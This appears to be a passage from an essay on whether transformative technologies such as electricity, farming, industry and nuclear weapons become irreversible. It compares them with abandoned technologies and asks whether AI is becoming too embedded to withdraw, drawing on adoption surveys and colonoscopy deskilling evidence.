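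Electricity may have been almost impossible to prevent long before it was hard to reverse. By the 1880s, engineers in several rich countries knew how to build generators and had customers waiting, and a government that banned them would mostly have hurt its own industries. Yet it could still have removed the few existing machines within months.

The form of the system was less certain. Edison's stations supplied direct current, which flows in one direction, while his rivals promoted alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. According to Invention & Technology's *Engine-Driven Dynamo*, large central stations commonly used direct-current generators driven by steam engines until the steam turbine replaced them after 1900.

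In 1893 a textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, asked for bids to bring power from a nearby river. Devine reports that Westinghouse and Siemens-Halske both proposed direct current, with large motors turning the mill's shafts. General Electric offered seventeen alternating-current motors of 65 horsepower each, which would hang from the ceiling and drive the machines in groups. These motors did not spark, which mattered in a room full of cotton lint. The owners chose this bid although it was the most expensive.

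Alternating current also had a general advantage, because transformers could raise and lower its voltage cheaply and nothing comparable existed for direct current. Higher voltage reduces the power lost in transmission. A line that carries power P at voltage V needs a current I = P/V and loses I²R as heat, where R is the resistance of the wire, so at ten times the voltage it needs a tenth of the current and loses a hundredth as much power. A company that wanted to send power a long way therefore had a good reason to choose alternating current, regardless of which system had reached the market first. Although the contest was open for a decade or so, its result was probably not an accident.

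Smaller choices were more accidental. Eastern Japan uses alternating current at 50 cycles a second and western Japan at 60, because Tokyo bought its early generators from Germany and Osaka bought its from the United States. More than a century later, the country still has both. After the 2011 earthquake shut down power stations in the east, companies in the west could send only limited power, because it all had to pass through a few converter stations. The split is a clear case of path dependence, but Japan would be about as rich and as democratic if the whole country had chosen 50 cycles.

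### What the case supports

Electricity is strong evidence that a technology can become practically impossible to withdraw, at least at any speed that a government might attempt.

Electrification is weaker evidence that a technology can put civilisation on a different path. A world that had never electrified would surely be very different from ours, with no computers or modern hospitals. But electricity was probably coming in any case, so its invention mostly affected when it arrived. Economists also struggle to separate the effects of electrification from those of other changes, as the dispute over the 1920s shows.

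Nothing in the historical record suggests that electricity made anyone's values or institutions permanent. Democracies and dictatorships both electrified, some through private companies and others through state ministries. Electrification was one of the Soviet Union's first major national projects, and the power stations kept running after the state dissolved in 1991. People there could change their form of government even though they could not practically have given up electricity.

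### A slow and uneven change

Some of the best evidence on how unevenly electricity spread comes from armed forces. Ding and Dafoe argue that military theorists pay too much attention to single inventions, such as the nuclear bomb, and not enough to general-purpose technologies. They expect a general-purpose technology to affect armed forces only after a long delay, through many small improvements and through the productivity of the factories that supply the military.

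Some military uses of electricity took years or decades to develop. The British fleet acquired wireless telegraphs in 1900 but had only a patchy worldwide network by 1914. The US Navy took about fifteen years to integrate radio fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board ship. Heinrich Hertz discovered in 1888 that radio waves reflect off objects, the principle behind radar, but radar did not become important in war until the 1940s.

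People at the time also predicted the effects of electricity badly. Magazines predicted electric rays that would destroy whole armies. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who had invented many electrical devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever", but in the First World War British radio intelligence helped defeat Germany's submarines.

Countries did not benefit equally from electrification. Russia jammed Japanese radio signals in 1904, the first use of electronic warfare, but its electrical industry was weak and depended on imported parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had only twenty-five telephones. The Russians lacked the skill to encrypt their messages, so the Germans could follow Russian orders, and took about 100,000 prisoners. Russia took until 1930 to generate as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910.

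Ding and Dafoe compare electricity with submarines to check that Russia was not simply bad at every new technology. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and the best of them matched foreign designs. The comparison is clever but imperfect, because submarines themselves ran on electric motors and Russia depended on Germany for their engines. Ding and Dafoe may also exaggerate some of the delays. Their example of the late electrification of guns in the army is the minigun, a rapid-fire weapon from the 1950s that has little in common with the central firing systems on battleships. As they acknowledge, one case is not enough to establish a general rule.

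Uneven adoption matters for any claim about irreversibility, because one group may be unable to do without a technology that another could lose without noticing. In 1914, a British admiral already relied on radio to coordinate his fleet, while most Russian soldiers had never used a telephone.

### "AI is the new electricity"

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the research team Google Brain, popularised the slogan "AI is the new electricity" in a 2017 speech. Ding and Dafoe date the present wave of AI to the early 2010s and calculate that, if AI follows the same timetable as electricity, its main military effects might not appear until around the 2050s.

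That date deserves little confidence because it applies one technology's timetable to another, and Ding and Dafoe themselves mention evidence that the wait for productivity gains has become shorter with successive general-purpose technologies. David, who made the comparison between dynamos and computers famous, had warned a year earlier that it would have "many limitations" if people took it very literally (David 1989). A later paper, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, defends the parallel against sceptics who think that electrification and computerisation have little in common, but AI might not follow the dynamo's path even if computers did.

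Transformative AI would probably take effect faster than electrification did. Utilities had to string wires across a continent, and owners had to wait for their factories to wear out. An AI company can reach its customers through computers and networks they already have. An AI system might also help to reorganise the business that uses it, which an electric motor could not do for a factory.

Electrification is a useful guide to how dependence on a technology develops. Factory owners who merely replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little and could easily change back, while those who rebuilt their factories around electricity gained a lot but could not easily reverse the change. If AI follows the same pattern, it will be easy to remove from a business that only adds a chatbot to its old procedures, but not from one that redesigns all its work around AI and dismisses the staff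 who knew the old procedures. Disappointing early productivity figures would then be a sign that AI was still easy to withdraw, but not that it would remain so.

AI is also easier to give up than electricity, at least for now, because people can do its work. When a translation program fails, a human translator can usually do the job more slowly, but nurses cannot run a hospital's scanners by hand when the power fails. This difference will last as long as enough people keep the skills.

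The comparison with electrification could be falsely reassuring about politics. Electric current is the same whoever generates it, and it affects what people believe only when it powers something like a radio. An AI system can answer questions, monitor people and make decisions, and its developers can train it to favour particular views or obey a particular government. Soviet power stations worked just as well for the states that came after 1991, but an AI system that a regime had trained to keep it in power might not work as well for a new government.

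## Farming, industry, nuclear weapons and technologies that were given up

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's other precedents are farming, the industrial revolution and nuclear weapons. All three look as permanent as electricity, but for different reasons. People have also given up or lost several technologies that once seemed important. Comparing the two groups helps explain what makes a technology stay.

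### Farming and the population ratchet

Farming feeds far more people from the same land than foraging does. Foragers have usually lived at densities between one person per 100 square kilometres and one per square kilometre, although rich coasts and rivers have supported more. The Earth has about 130 million square kilometres of ice-free land, so even at one person per square kilometre everywhere, foraging would feed fewer than one in fifty of the people now alive.

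Farming becomes harder to give up as the population grows beyond what foraging can feed. Suppose a valley can feed 100 foragers or 2,000 farmers, and that its 100 inhabitants take up farming and increase by 0.5% a year. After 25 years there are 113 of them, so they could go back to foraging if a few families moved away. After 140 years there are 200, and half would have to leave or starve. After 600 years the valley is full and foraging could feed only one person in twenty, although no one decided to make farming permanent.

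This process is often called a ratchet, because farming increases the population, which then depends on farming. The ratchet would keep people farming even if they disliked the result. The skeletons of many early farmers are shorter and have worse teeth than those of earlier foragers, which suggests that farming often made people's lives worse. Archaeologists disagree about how to read this evidence, but if farming did make lives worse, many farmers had a good reason to return to foraging, and most of their descendants still didn't.

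Farming, like electricity, became irreversible long after people first used it. People in the Near East were growing wild cereals by about 11,500 years ago, and domesticated varieties took perhaps two thousand years to replace them. During that time they still hunted and gathered much of their food, so they could have stopped farming.

Some groups did return to foraging:

- **Britain:** Farmers brought cereals to Britain in about 4000 BC. The archaeobotanists Chris Stevens and Dorian Fuller argued in 2012 that most people on the mainland gave up growing them several centuries later, relied on hazelnuts and livestock, and did not fully return to cereals until about 1500 BC. Others dispute how complete the change was, especially in Scotland.
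- **Utah:** The Fremont people grew maize for about a thousand years and had given it up by around 1300, probably because of drought.
- **The Chatham Islands:** The Moriori, whose Polynesian ancestors were farmers, settled these cold islands east of New Zealand around 1500. Their tropical crops would not grow there, so they lived on seals, fish and birds.
- **Thailand:** Genetic evidence suggests that the Mlabri, a small group of foragers in the north, descend from farmers who lived within the last thousand years.
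- **The Great Plains:** The Cheyenne grew maize in villages until they acquired horses, which made hunting bison much more productive. By the early nineteenth century most of them had given up farming.

Archaeologists once thought that the Stone Age seal hunters of the Baltic coast had given up farming, but ancient DNA has since shown that they descended mainly from foragers.

These groups were small or had plenty of land, and some had little choice because their crops had failed. The British farmers kept their cattle. The Cheyenne had an alternative that their ancestors lacked. None of the cases involves a dense farming population that chose to live on wild food.

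Foragers could also lose their land to more numerous farmers. In 1835 about 900 Māori landed on the Chatham Islands, killed around 300 Moriori and enslaved the rest. Farming was only part of the reason, because the invaders also had muskets and the Moriori had a tradition of not killing. But a people that gave up farming usually became less numerous, while its neighbours might keep farming and stay numerous.

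So farming was irreversible in practice for the world as a whole, though not for every group. It is less certain that farming put humanity on a path it would otherwise have missed, since people invented it independently in several places. Farming also did not determine how people would be governed, since farmers have lived under chiefs, emperors and elected assemblies.

### Industrial growth and earlier booms

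The economic historian Joel Mokyr, whom Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone quote, described the industrial revolution as a "phase transition" after which "the system's dynamics have been unalterably changed". A phase transition is a change like water turning to steam. The economy began to follow different rules, rather than just growing faster for a while.

Earlier booms are a reason to be careful with the word "unalterably". Goldstone (2002), in *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history*, argued that historians were wrong to describe premodern economies as stagnant apart from occasional crises. Many had "efflorescences", periods when population, living standards and cities all grew and technology improved. His examples include medieval Europe, the Dutch Golden Age and Qing China.

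Those booms faded. Amsterdam grew from about 30,000 people in 1585 to about 200,000 a century later, and the Dutch became the richest people in Europe. But Dutch incomes per head were little higher in 1800 than at the height of the boom, so an observer in 1650 who concluded that the old rules no longer applied would have been wrong.

Such booms fade partly because population catches up. If better ploughs raise the harvest by 50% and the population then grows by 50%, each person has as much food as before. In England, wages rose after the Black Death killed a large share of workers, then fell in the sixteenth century as the population recovered. Growth is self-sustaining only if output grows faster than population and new improvements keep arriving as the gains from old ones run out.

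By that standard, the nineteenth century was different. The population of England and Wales rose from about 9 million in 1801 to 32.5 million in 1901, and real wages roughly doubled. British income per head is now more than ten times its level in 1820. The world has about eight times as many people as in 1800, and the average person is much richer.

The growth also did not depend on one industry. Goldstone (2015), in *Why and where did modern economic growth begin?*, defines modern growth as a sustained acceleration of income per head through innovation in many areas, including energy, materials, transport and the organisation of work and government. He distinguishes this from a single jump in productivity. His British examples from 1700 to 1740 alone include a steam pump, iron smelting with coke, a new way of making sulphuric acid and iron rails for carts. Chemicals, electricity and the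 motor car later provided new growth when cotton mills and railways no longer added much.

Growth also survived severe shocks. American output per head fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933, but by the early 1940s it had returned to its trend since 1870 of roughly 2% growth a year. Countries as different as Belgium, Japan and South Korea also industrialised, so growth did not end when Britain lost its lead.

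The length of the modern boom is weaker evidence of permanent change than it seems, because Europe's medieval expansion lasted about three centuries. The stronger evidence is that incomes rose while populations multiplied, which had not happened on anything like this scale in earlier booms. Goldstone does not deny this, and writes in *On Great Divergence, Great Convergence, Industrial Revolution, and California School* that nothing since the first metal tools and farming has had a greater impact. The record supports Mokyr's claim that the rules changed, but two hundred years of growth can't prove that they will never change back. Falling populations or a lack of new ideas could still end growth.

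The industrial revolution could easily have failed to happen if Goldstone is right that it required many conditions to coincide and that only eighteenth-century Britain had them all. People had to value innovation and understand air pressure, entrepreneurs had to be able to profit from inventions without guilds or priests stopping them, and craftsmen had to be skilled enough to build and repair delicate machines. He thinks Britain had no general economic advantage over the leading parts of China or India as late as 1700.

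The historian Peer Vries, whose book Goldstone was reviewing, believes that Britain already had a substantial lead by then. Part of his evidence is that wages in London were far higher than in Asian cities. Goldstone replies that manufacturers built the early cotton mills in Lancashire and the ironworks in the Midlands, where wages were lower than in London.

If Goldstone is right, the industrial revolution was more path dependent than electrification, which several inventors were about to start anyway. But China and India might have met the same conditions a few centuries later. If so, the modern world would have come about eventually, and the industrial revolution determined only who became rich first and how that world was organised.

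Giving up industrial technology would be harder now, because the population has again grown to depend on it. By common estimates, nearly half the world's population depends for food on synthetic fertiliser, which factories make using nitrogen from the air.

### Whether people could forget how to build the bomb

If every nuclear warhead disappeared tonight, hospitals, farms and the rest of daily life would carry on. States have already scrapped most of the nuclear weapons they once had, cutting the world total from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000 today. The usual argument that nuclear weapons are irreversible is that people can't unlearn how to make them, so a world without them would always be at risk of a race to rebuild.

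MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, disputed the idea that nuclear weapons can't be uninvented. They were sociologists at the University of Edinburgh who had interviewed weapons designers at the two main American laboratories, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. They argued that building a bomb takes tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and can't fully write down. If design work stopped and the last designers died without training successors, nuclear weapons would be "uninvented" in an important but qualified sense. Anyone who wanted them again would have to repeat something like the original invention.

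The physicists who built the first bomb had expected the design to be easy. Mackenzie and Spinardi report in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their argument, that the future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because the work would be too simple. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

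Copying the bomb was also hard. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the design that the Americans tested the following month. Stalin gave the project top priority, yet Soviet scientists needed four years to explode a copy, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos also took longer to build a bomb for Britain than the original had taken.

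The Soviet Union's four-year delay in building the bomb is ambiguous evidence. The country was in ruins after the war, and producing enough plutonium took an enormous effort, however well its designers understood the bomb. Even if lack of skill caused the whole delay, four years is short compared with what people usually mean by permanent.

An American experiment suggests the opposite. In 1964 the Livermore laboratory began the Nth Country Experiment, asking young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* reports that they could use only unclassified information and that the aim was to see whether they could produce a "credible weapon design". Within about three years they had a design that the laboratory's experts thought would work.

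But the physicists never built their bomb or produced any material for it, and the laboratory's experts told them how their imaginary tests would have turned out. The experiment therefore shows only that a few capable people can recover the design, not the craft of making a bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that people who took short cuts might assemble a crude device reasonably quickly. They were mainly describing the arsenals of the great powers, which at the time relied on computer programs of up to a million lines and, in the United States, on no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers.

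The United States later lost one of these skills by accident. Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. The plant that made it closed, and when the government wanted more in the 2000s, engineers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, tried for several years and could not duplicate it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*. Government auditors found that the responsible agency had kept few records and many experienced staff had retired. Los Alamos later discovered that the process depended on an impurity in the original ingredients, which the first makers had not known about.

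The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy organisation, argued that the auditors had blamed bad management rather than a general loss of expertise. Fogbank added $69 million to the cost of the programme. The agency said it had solved the problem and the new material was at least as good as the old. So a country with a large nuclear industry lost the skill within about a decade and recovered it within another. Without that industry, recovery would presumably have taken much longer.

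Forgetting therefore slows rearmament but does not rule it out. A five-year delay could still be very valuable, since other governments would have time to detect the work and respond. American intelligence, for example, was able to follow South Africa's small secret programme in some detail.

### South Africa and irreversible disarmament

South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons itself and then given them all up. On 26 February 1990, President F. W. de Klerk ordered the destruction of six complete bombs and a partly finished seventh, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation. Each complete bomb contained an estimated 50 to 60 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most states from having nuclear weapons, in July 1991. De Klerk told parliament about the bombs only in March 1993,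 and international inspectors confirmed later that year that they were gone.

South Africa disarmed in unusually favourable circumstances. The Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, and the country had no nuclear-armed rival. Ukraine, by contrast, had sent Russia about 1,900 strategic warheads left over from the Soviet Union by 1996, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine never had the codes to launch the warheads, so keeping them might not have protected it, but other governments have good reason to wonder whether it would have.

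South Africa also kept the uranium from its bombs for civilian use, under international inspection. Pretorius (2024), in *Staying the course*, found that South African policymakers see disarmament as irreversible once such material is out of military hands and under inspection. She argues that the country would go further, giving up the uranium and its right to enrich more, only if the nuclear-armed states made similar efforts.

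Diplomats have endorsed a "principle of irreversibility" in nuclear disarmament since 2000. Wilton Park's *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (2024), the report of a conference at a British government venue, noted that the term still had no clear common definition. Politicians use the word for opposite purposes. American negotiators demanded the "irreversible" denuclearisation of North Korea, while Kim Jong-un declared in 2022 that his country's status as a nuclear power was irreversible.

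Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats irreversibility as a matter of degree. At the lowest level, a state takes its warheads apart but keeps the components and factories. At a higher level, it also destroys the factories, as the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons requires. A state could go further by closing its civilian reactors and enrichment plants, accepting limits on other major weapons, and finally ceasing to see military power as a source of status. Ritchie does not think any of these steps could guarantee that disarmament would be permanent, since a state determined to rebuild regardless of time and cost would probably manage it.

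He borrows a distinction between weak and strong decline. In weak decline, people stop using a technology but keep the materials, skills and organisations, so they can easily start again. In strong decline, these have disappeared or lost their connections. In Ritchie's account, the American weapons programme was in weak decline in the 1990s and could have slid into strong decline. Senior officials lost interest, ambitious officers avoided nuclear careers, and experienced designers left. Critics called this "structural disarmament", and the government eventually acted to stop it.

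This happened to the most powerful nuclear state without any decision to disarm, which suggests that an arsenal lasts only while people keep working on it. This counts against treating nuclear weapons as irreversible. But the American government noticed the decline and reversed it because it wanted to keep the weapons. Ritchie's strongest safeguard is therefore a change in what people want. He points out that it is hard to imagine Britain making slavery or chemical warfare respectable again, although it has the means to do both.

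### Technologies that people gave up or lost

Tokugawa Japan is the best-known case of a country that supposedly gave up an important weapon. Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers. Guns helped decide the battle of Nagashino in 1575. After the Tokugawa family took control in the early 1600s, its government restricted gunmaking. The last major fighting ended in 1638. When an American fleet arrived in 1853 to demand trade, Japanese firearms had hardly changed in two centuries.

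Noel Perrin made this story famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), which presents it as proof that a society can give up a technology. Later historians, including David Howell, have shown that he exaggerated and that Japan never gave up guns. It gave up large-scale warfare and lost interest in improving its guns, but villagers kept many of them to protect their crops from animals, and samurai went on studying gunnery.

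Japan could neglect firearms for more than two hundred years because one government controlled the whole country and no foreign power attacked. After the arrival of an American fleet showed that a foreign attack was possible, Japanese lords bought modern rifles in large numbers, and both sides used them in the civil war of 1868.

People in Tasmania seem to have lost technologies without deciding to give them up. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia about 12,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians numbered perhaps 4,000 and had about two dozen kinds of tool, far fewer than people on the mainland had. Archaeologists have found that the Tasmanians' ancestors made bone tools and caught fish, but had stopped doing both by about 3,500 years ago.

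In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that the population had been too small to maintain difficult skills. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilful person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better by luck or experiment. A larger group has more chances to produce one of these improvements. The average level of skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*),

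where α is how far a typical copy falls short, β is how much copies vary, and *N* is the number of learners. Skill improves only if *N* is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). For a simple skill with α/β = 5, about 83 learners are enough. For a harder one with α/β = 9, the group needs about 4,550. If a population shrank from 5,000 to 4,000, people would continue to get better at the simple skill while the hard one slowly disappeared.

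Critics dispute both the model and the facts. Dwight Read argued that the tools foragers use depend mainly on their environment and how often they move, and that the Tasmanians had the tools they needed. Fishing may have been a poor use of time on an island with plenty of seals and shellfish. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and three colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support population size as a general explanation. In the model's favor, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd had found in 2010 that larger Pacific island populations had more kinds of fishing tool, but they compared only ten societies.

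If Henrich is right, the relevant number is how many people are learning a skill, which can be tiny even in a country of 300 million. Nuclear weapons design is an example. But written records and computer models make copying far more accurate, so his formula is not a sound way to predict when weapons designers will lose their skills.

Governments deliberately gave up CFCs. Chemists developed these gases in 1928 for refrigerators, and by the late 1980s factories were producing about a million tonnes a year for cooling, spray cans and foam. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Every country has since joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Under the protocol and its later amendments, rich countries stopped nearly all production by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010.

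The protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund paid poorer members to switch, so countries had an economic incentive to join. Scientists could also check compliance by measuring CFCs in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell again.

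Withdrawing CFCs was much quicker than undoing their effects. Some of the gases stay in the atmosphere for about a century, and scientists do not expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover fully until around 2066. Many of the replacement gases also warm the climate, so governments agreed in 2016 to reduce them too.

Leaded petrol took longer to disappear. American companies began selling it in 1923 because lead stopped engines from knocking. Governments started to restrict it in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that cleaned exhaust. In 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars. Refiners could prevent knocking in other ways at modest cost, so a country could ban lead without waiting for its neighbours. The average American now has over 90% less lead in their blood than in the late 1970s, but the damage to the brains of children who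 breathed the fumes is probably permanent.

Supersonic passenger flight ended because it was unprofitable. Concorde began regular service in 1976 and crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, half the time of an ordinary jet. But it used several times as much fuel per passenger, and many countries banned it from flying at supersonic speed over land because of the noise. Only 14 Concordes entered service, and the last retired in 2003. Engineers still know how to build supersonic airliners. An American company, Boom Supersonic, flew a small supersonic test plane in 2025 and plans to build an airliner.

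### Comparing the two groups

The entries in this table are rough judgements, but they show why some technologies were much easier to give up than others.

| Technology | Was there a substitute? | Did essential services depend on it? | Was there a penalty for abandoning it alone? | Was an agreement enforceable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kept** | | | | |
| Farming | Only for small groups with plenty of land | Yes, nearly all food | Often, because farming neighbours were more numerous | Nobody tried |
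| Industrial technology | Not for today's population | Yes | Yes, both economic and military | Nobody tried |
| Nuclear weapons | Partly, through allies and conventional forces | No | Little for South Africa, perhaps severe for others | Only in part |
| **Given up or lost** | | | | |
| Guns in Japanese warfare | Yes, older weapons | No | None before 1853 | Yes, by one government |
| Fishing and bone tools in Tasmania | Yes, other food and tools | Apparently not | None, because there were no rivals | Not needed |
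| CFCs | Yes, within a few years | Yes, refrigeration | A modest cost | Yes, through trade rules and monitoring |
| Leaded petrol | Yes | No, because unleaded petrol worked | Hardly any | Not needed |
| Supersonic airliners | Yes, slower jets | No | None | Not needed |

Every technology in the second group had a substitute that people could live with. CFCs are the most informative case because food and medicine depended on refrigeration by the 1980s. People could still give up CFCs because they needed cold storage, not a particular gas. So when someone says that society depends on a technology, society may depend only on the job the technology does.

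Nuclear weapons show that a technology can also persist when no essential service depends on it. States keep them mainly because they fear that a rival would be the only one to have them. Better substitutes would do little to remove that fear, though inspections might reduce it. Farming is hard to give up for an almost entirely different reason, which is that foraging could not feed eight billion people, however thorough the inspections were.

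Biological weapons are a partial exception to the pattern of rivalry. The United States renounced them in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, a decision made easier by having nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Both countries joined a 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons without providing for inspections, and the Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme. The ban has been valuable, but the Soviet violation shows that such promises are unreliable when nobody can check whether they are kept.

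### How technologies get onto the list

The precedents in the first group are not a random sample. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone looked at technologies that historians already regarded as transformative, and observed that all of them had brought practically irreversible change. But historians draw up such lists long afterwards, when they know which technologies lasted.

Suppose 100 technologies look transformative twenty years after they appear, but only 30 last. A century later, a historian chooses twenty great technologies from those 30. All twenty will be hard to reverse, but a new technology that looks equally transformative at twenty years would have only a 30% chance of lasting. The real proportion is unknown because nobody has kept a list of the technologies that looked transformative at the time.

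The definition of a general-purpose technology adds to the problem because it requires that a technology "eventually comes to be widely used", which excludes any that failed to spread, however promising. Anyone who argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and will therefore last like the others has already assumed part of the conclusion, namely that AI will be widely used.

Goldstone makes a similar complaint about explanations of the industrial revolution. Scholars who know that Europe industrialised first look for something unusual about Europe, such as constant wars between its states, and explain how it must have helped. He points out that if China had industrialised first, they could have argued just as easily that war had ruined Europe while China benefited from peace, low taxes and a huge market. It is similarly easy to explain why a technology was bound to last once we know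 that it did.

The second group has the opposite bias, since its technologies were chosen because people abandoned them. It also leans towards famous cases with a clear ending. As Ritchie notes, researchers have hardly studied how people deliberately dismantle large technical systems, so there may be other useful examples that nobody has described.

Some losses were much larger than the loss of Concorde. Greek palace officials wrote in a script called Linear B until the palaces burned down around 1200 BC. Writing then disappeared from most of Greece for about four hundred years, until the Greeks adapted the Phoenician alphabet. In Britain, within a few decades of the end of Roman rule in about 410, people largely stopped using coins, making pottery on the wheel and building in mortared stone. Writing and money have as many uses as almost any technology, and lists that include them seldom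 mention that whole societies have lost them.

These societies lost writing or coins unintentionally, when the governments and trade that supported them collapsed, and many people suffered badly. Such cases show that even a very useful technology can disappear, but not that one can be withdrawn safely.

A fairer sample would include technologies that people thought transformative before they knew the outcome. Nuclear power would have been on almost any such list in the 1950s, when the head of the American Atomic Energy Commission predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". Its share of the world's electricity peaked at about 17% in the 1990s and has since fallen to about 9%. Italy closed its last reactors in 1990 and Germany in 2023, and both could do without them because they had other ways to generate or buy electricity.

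## Whether AI is becoming too embedded to withdraw

Historians can explain why farming lasted because they know that it did. Nobody has that advantage with AI, so people who expect it to be just as hard to give up have to argue from the way it is spreading now. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI is entering most of the functions that people cannot do without, such as medicine, payments and government.
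2. As it does, people and institutions lose the skills, staff and procedures they would need to manage without it.
3. Withdrawing AI then costs more than anyone will pay, or requires rivals to act together when they can't.
4. The change is therefore practically irreversible.

The first premise can be true while the second is false. A hospital might use AI in every department and still employ people who can do all the work without it.

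The answer also depends on what counts as AI. Banks have used neural networks to spot stolen cards since the 1990s, and few could now check every payment by hand, so these older systems may already be too embedded to remove. Today's dispute is mostly about large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and agents, programs that use these models to carry out long tasks with little supervision.

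### Use and dependence

ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by October 2025, according to Sam Altman, the head of its maker, OpenAI. That is about one person in ten worldwide. But the figure includes both people who asked for a recipe and people who run a business with ChatGPT, with no distinction between them.

Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on the survey question. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Until late 2025 it asked only about use in producing goods and services, and Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* put the employment-weighted share at about 11% and falling. The Bureau has since asked about use in any business function. The share of firms reporting such use rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers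 for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. The dip of late 2025 did not last, although the broader question accounts for part of the higher level.

Other surveys find many more users. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarises a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation. ANI's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a survey by the bank Goldman Sachs of 2,473 former participants in its training programme for small businesses. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also published figures on small firms in *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026).

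| Survey | Firms using AI | How much seems to depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| NBER, late 2025 to January 2026 | 69% | 89% of firms saw no effect on productivity over three years |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | 86% | 15% had fully integrated AI into their core operations |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026 | 66% | 78% of users said that limiting access would slow their growth |

Goldman Sachs's former trainees are probably keener on new tools than most business owners, and the Chamber benefits from figures that discourage regulation. Even if the figures are accurate, growing more slowly is much less serious than being unable to operate.

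Most of these firms also still employ the people who did the work before, so they could go back to working without AI. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% of owners who used AI said it had not changed the size of their workforce, and over 90% of the firms in the NBER survey reported no effect on employment.

Businesses may be growing more dependent on AI, though. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of AI users in Goldman Sachs's surveys who used it for financial analysis and planning rose from 18% to 42%, while the share who used it to write marketing material fell. About three-quarters had no formal policy on how employees may use AI, so some owners may not know how much of their business already relies on it.

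The heaviest users are the AI companies. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI was writing more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI now produces most of the code at major AI companies.

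The companies reported these figures themselves, and all of them sell coding tools. The figures also overstate what a company would lose by giving up AI. If Claude stopped working, Anthropic's engineers, who now write a fifth of the code themselves, would write more by hand and drop the work that was worth doing only because AI made it easy.

People at OpenAI still understand their agents' work well enough to correct it. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. But agents have taken over some of the troubleshooting that internal support teams used to do, and employees now turn to those teams less often. If OpenAI shrinks the teams as a result, it will lose some of the people who could take that work back if the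 agents were withdrawn.

An AI company that gave up AI would fall behind. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI was much of the reason, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The AI industry may therefore already be close to satisfying the second premise, but it is unusual because its staff build the tools they depend on and can adapt them to their own work.

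### Doctors who stop looking

The best-known evidence that people lose skills to AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025). The software marks suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. After it was introduced, the doctors used it on some dates and not on others.

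Budzyń and colleagues studied whether the doctors had become worse at working alone. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after it was introduced. They measured the share of these examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

| Period | AI used in the examination? | Examinations | Share with an adenoma found |
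|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

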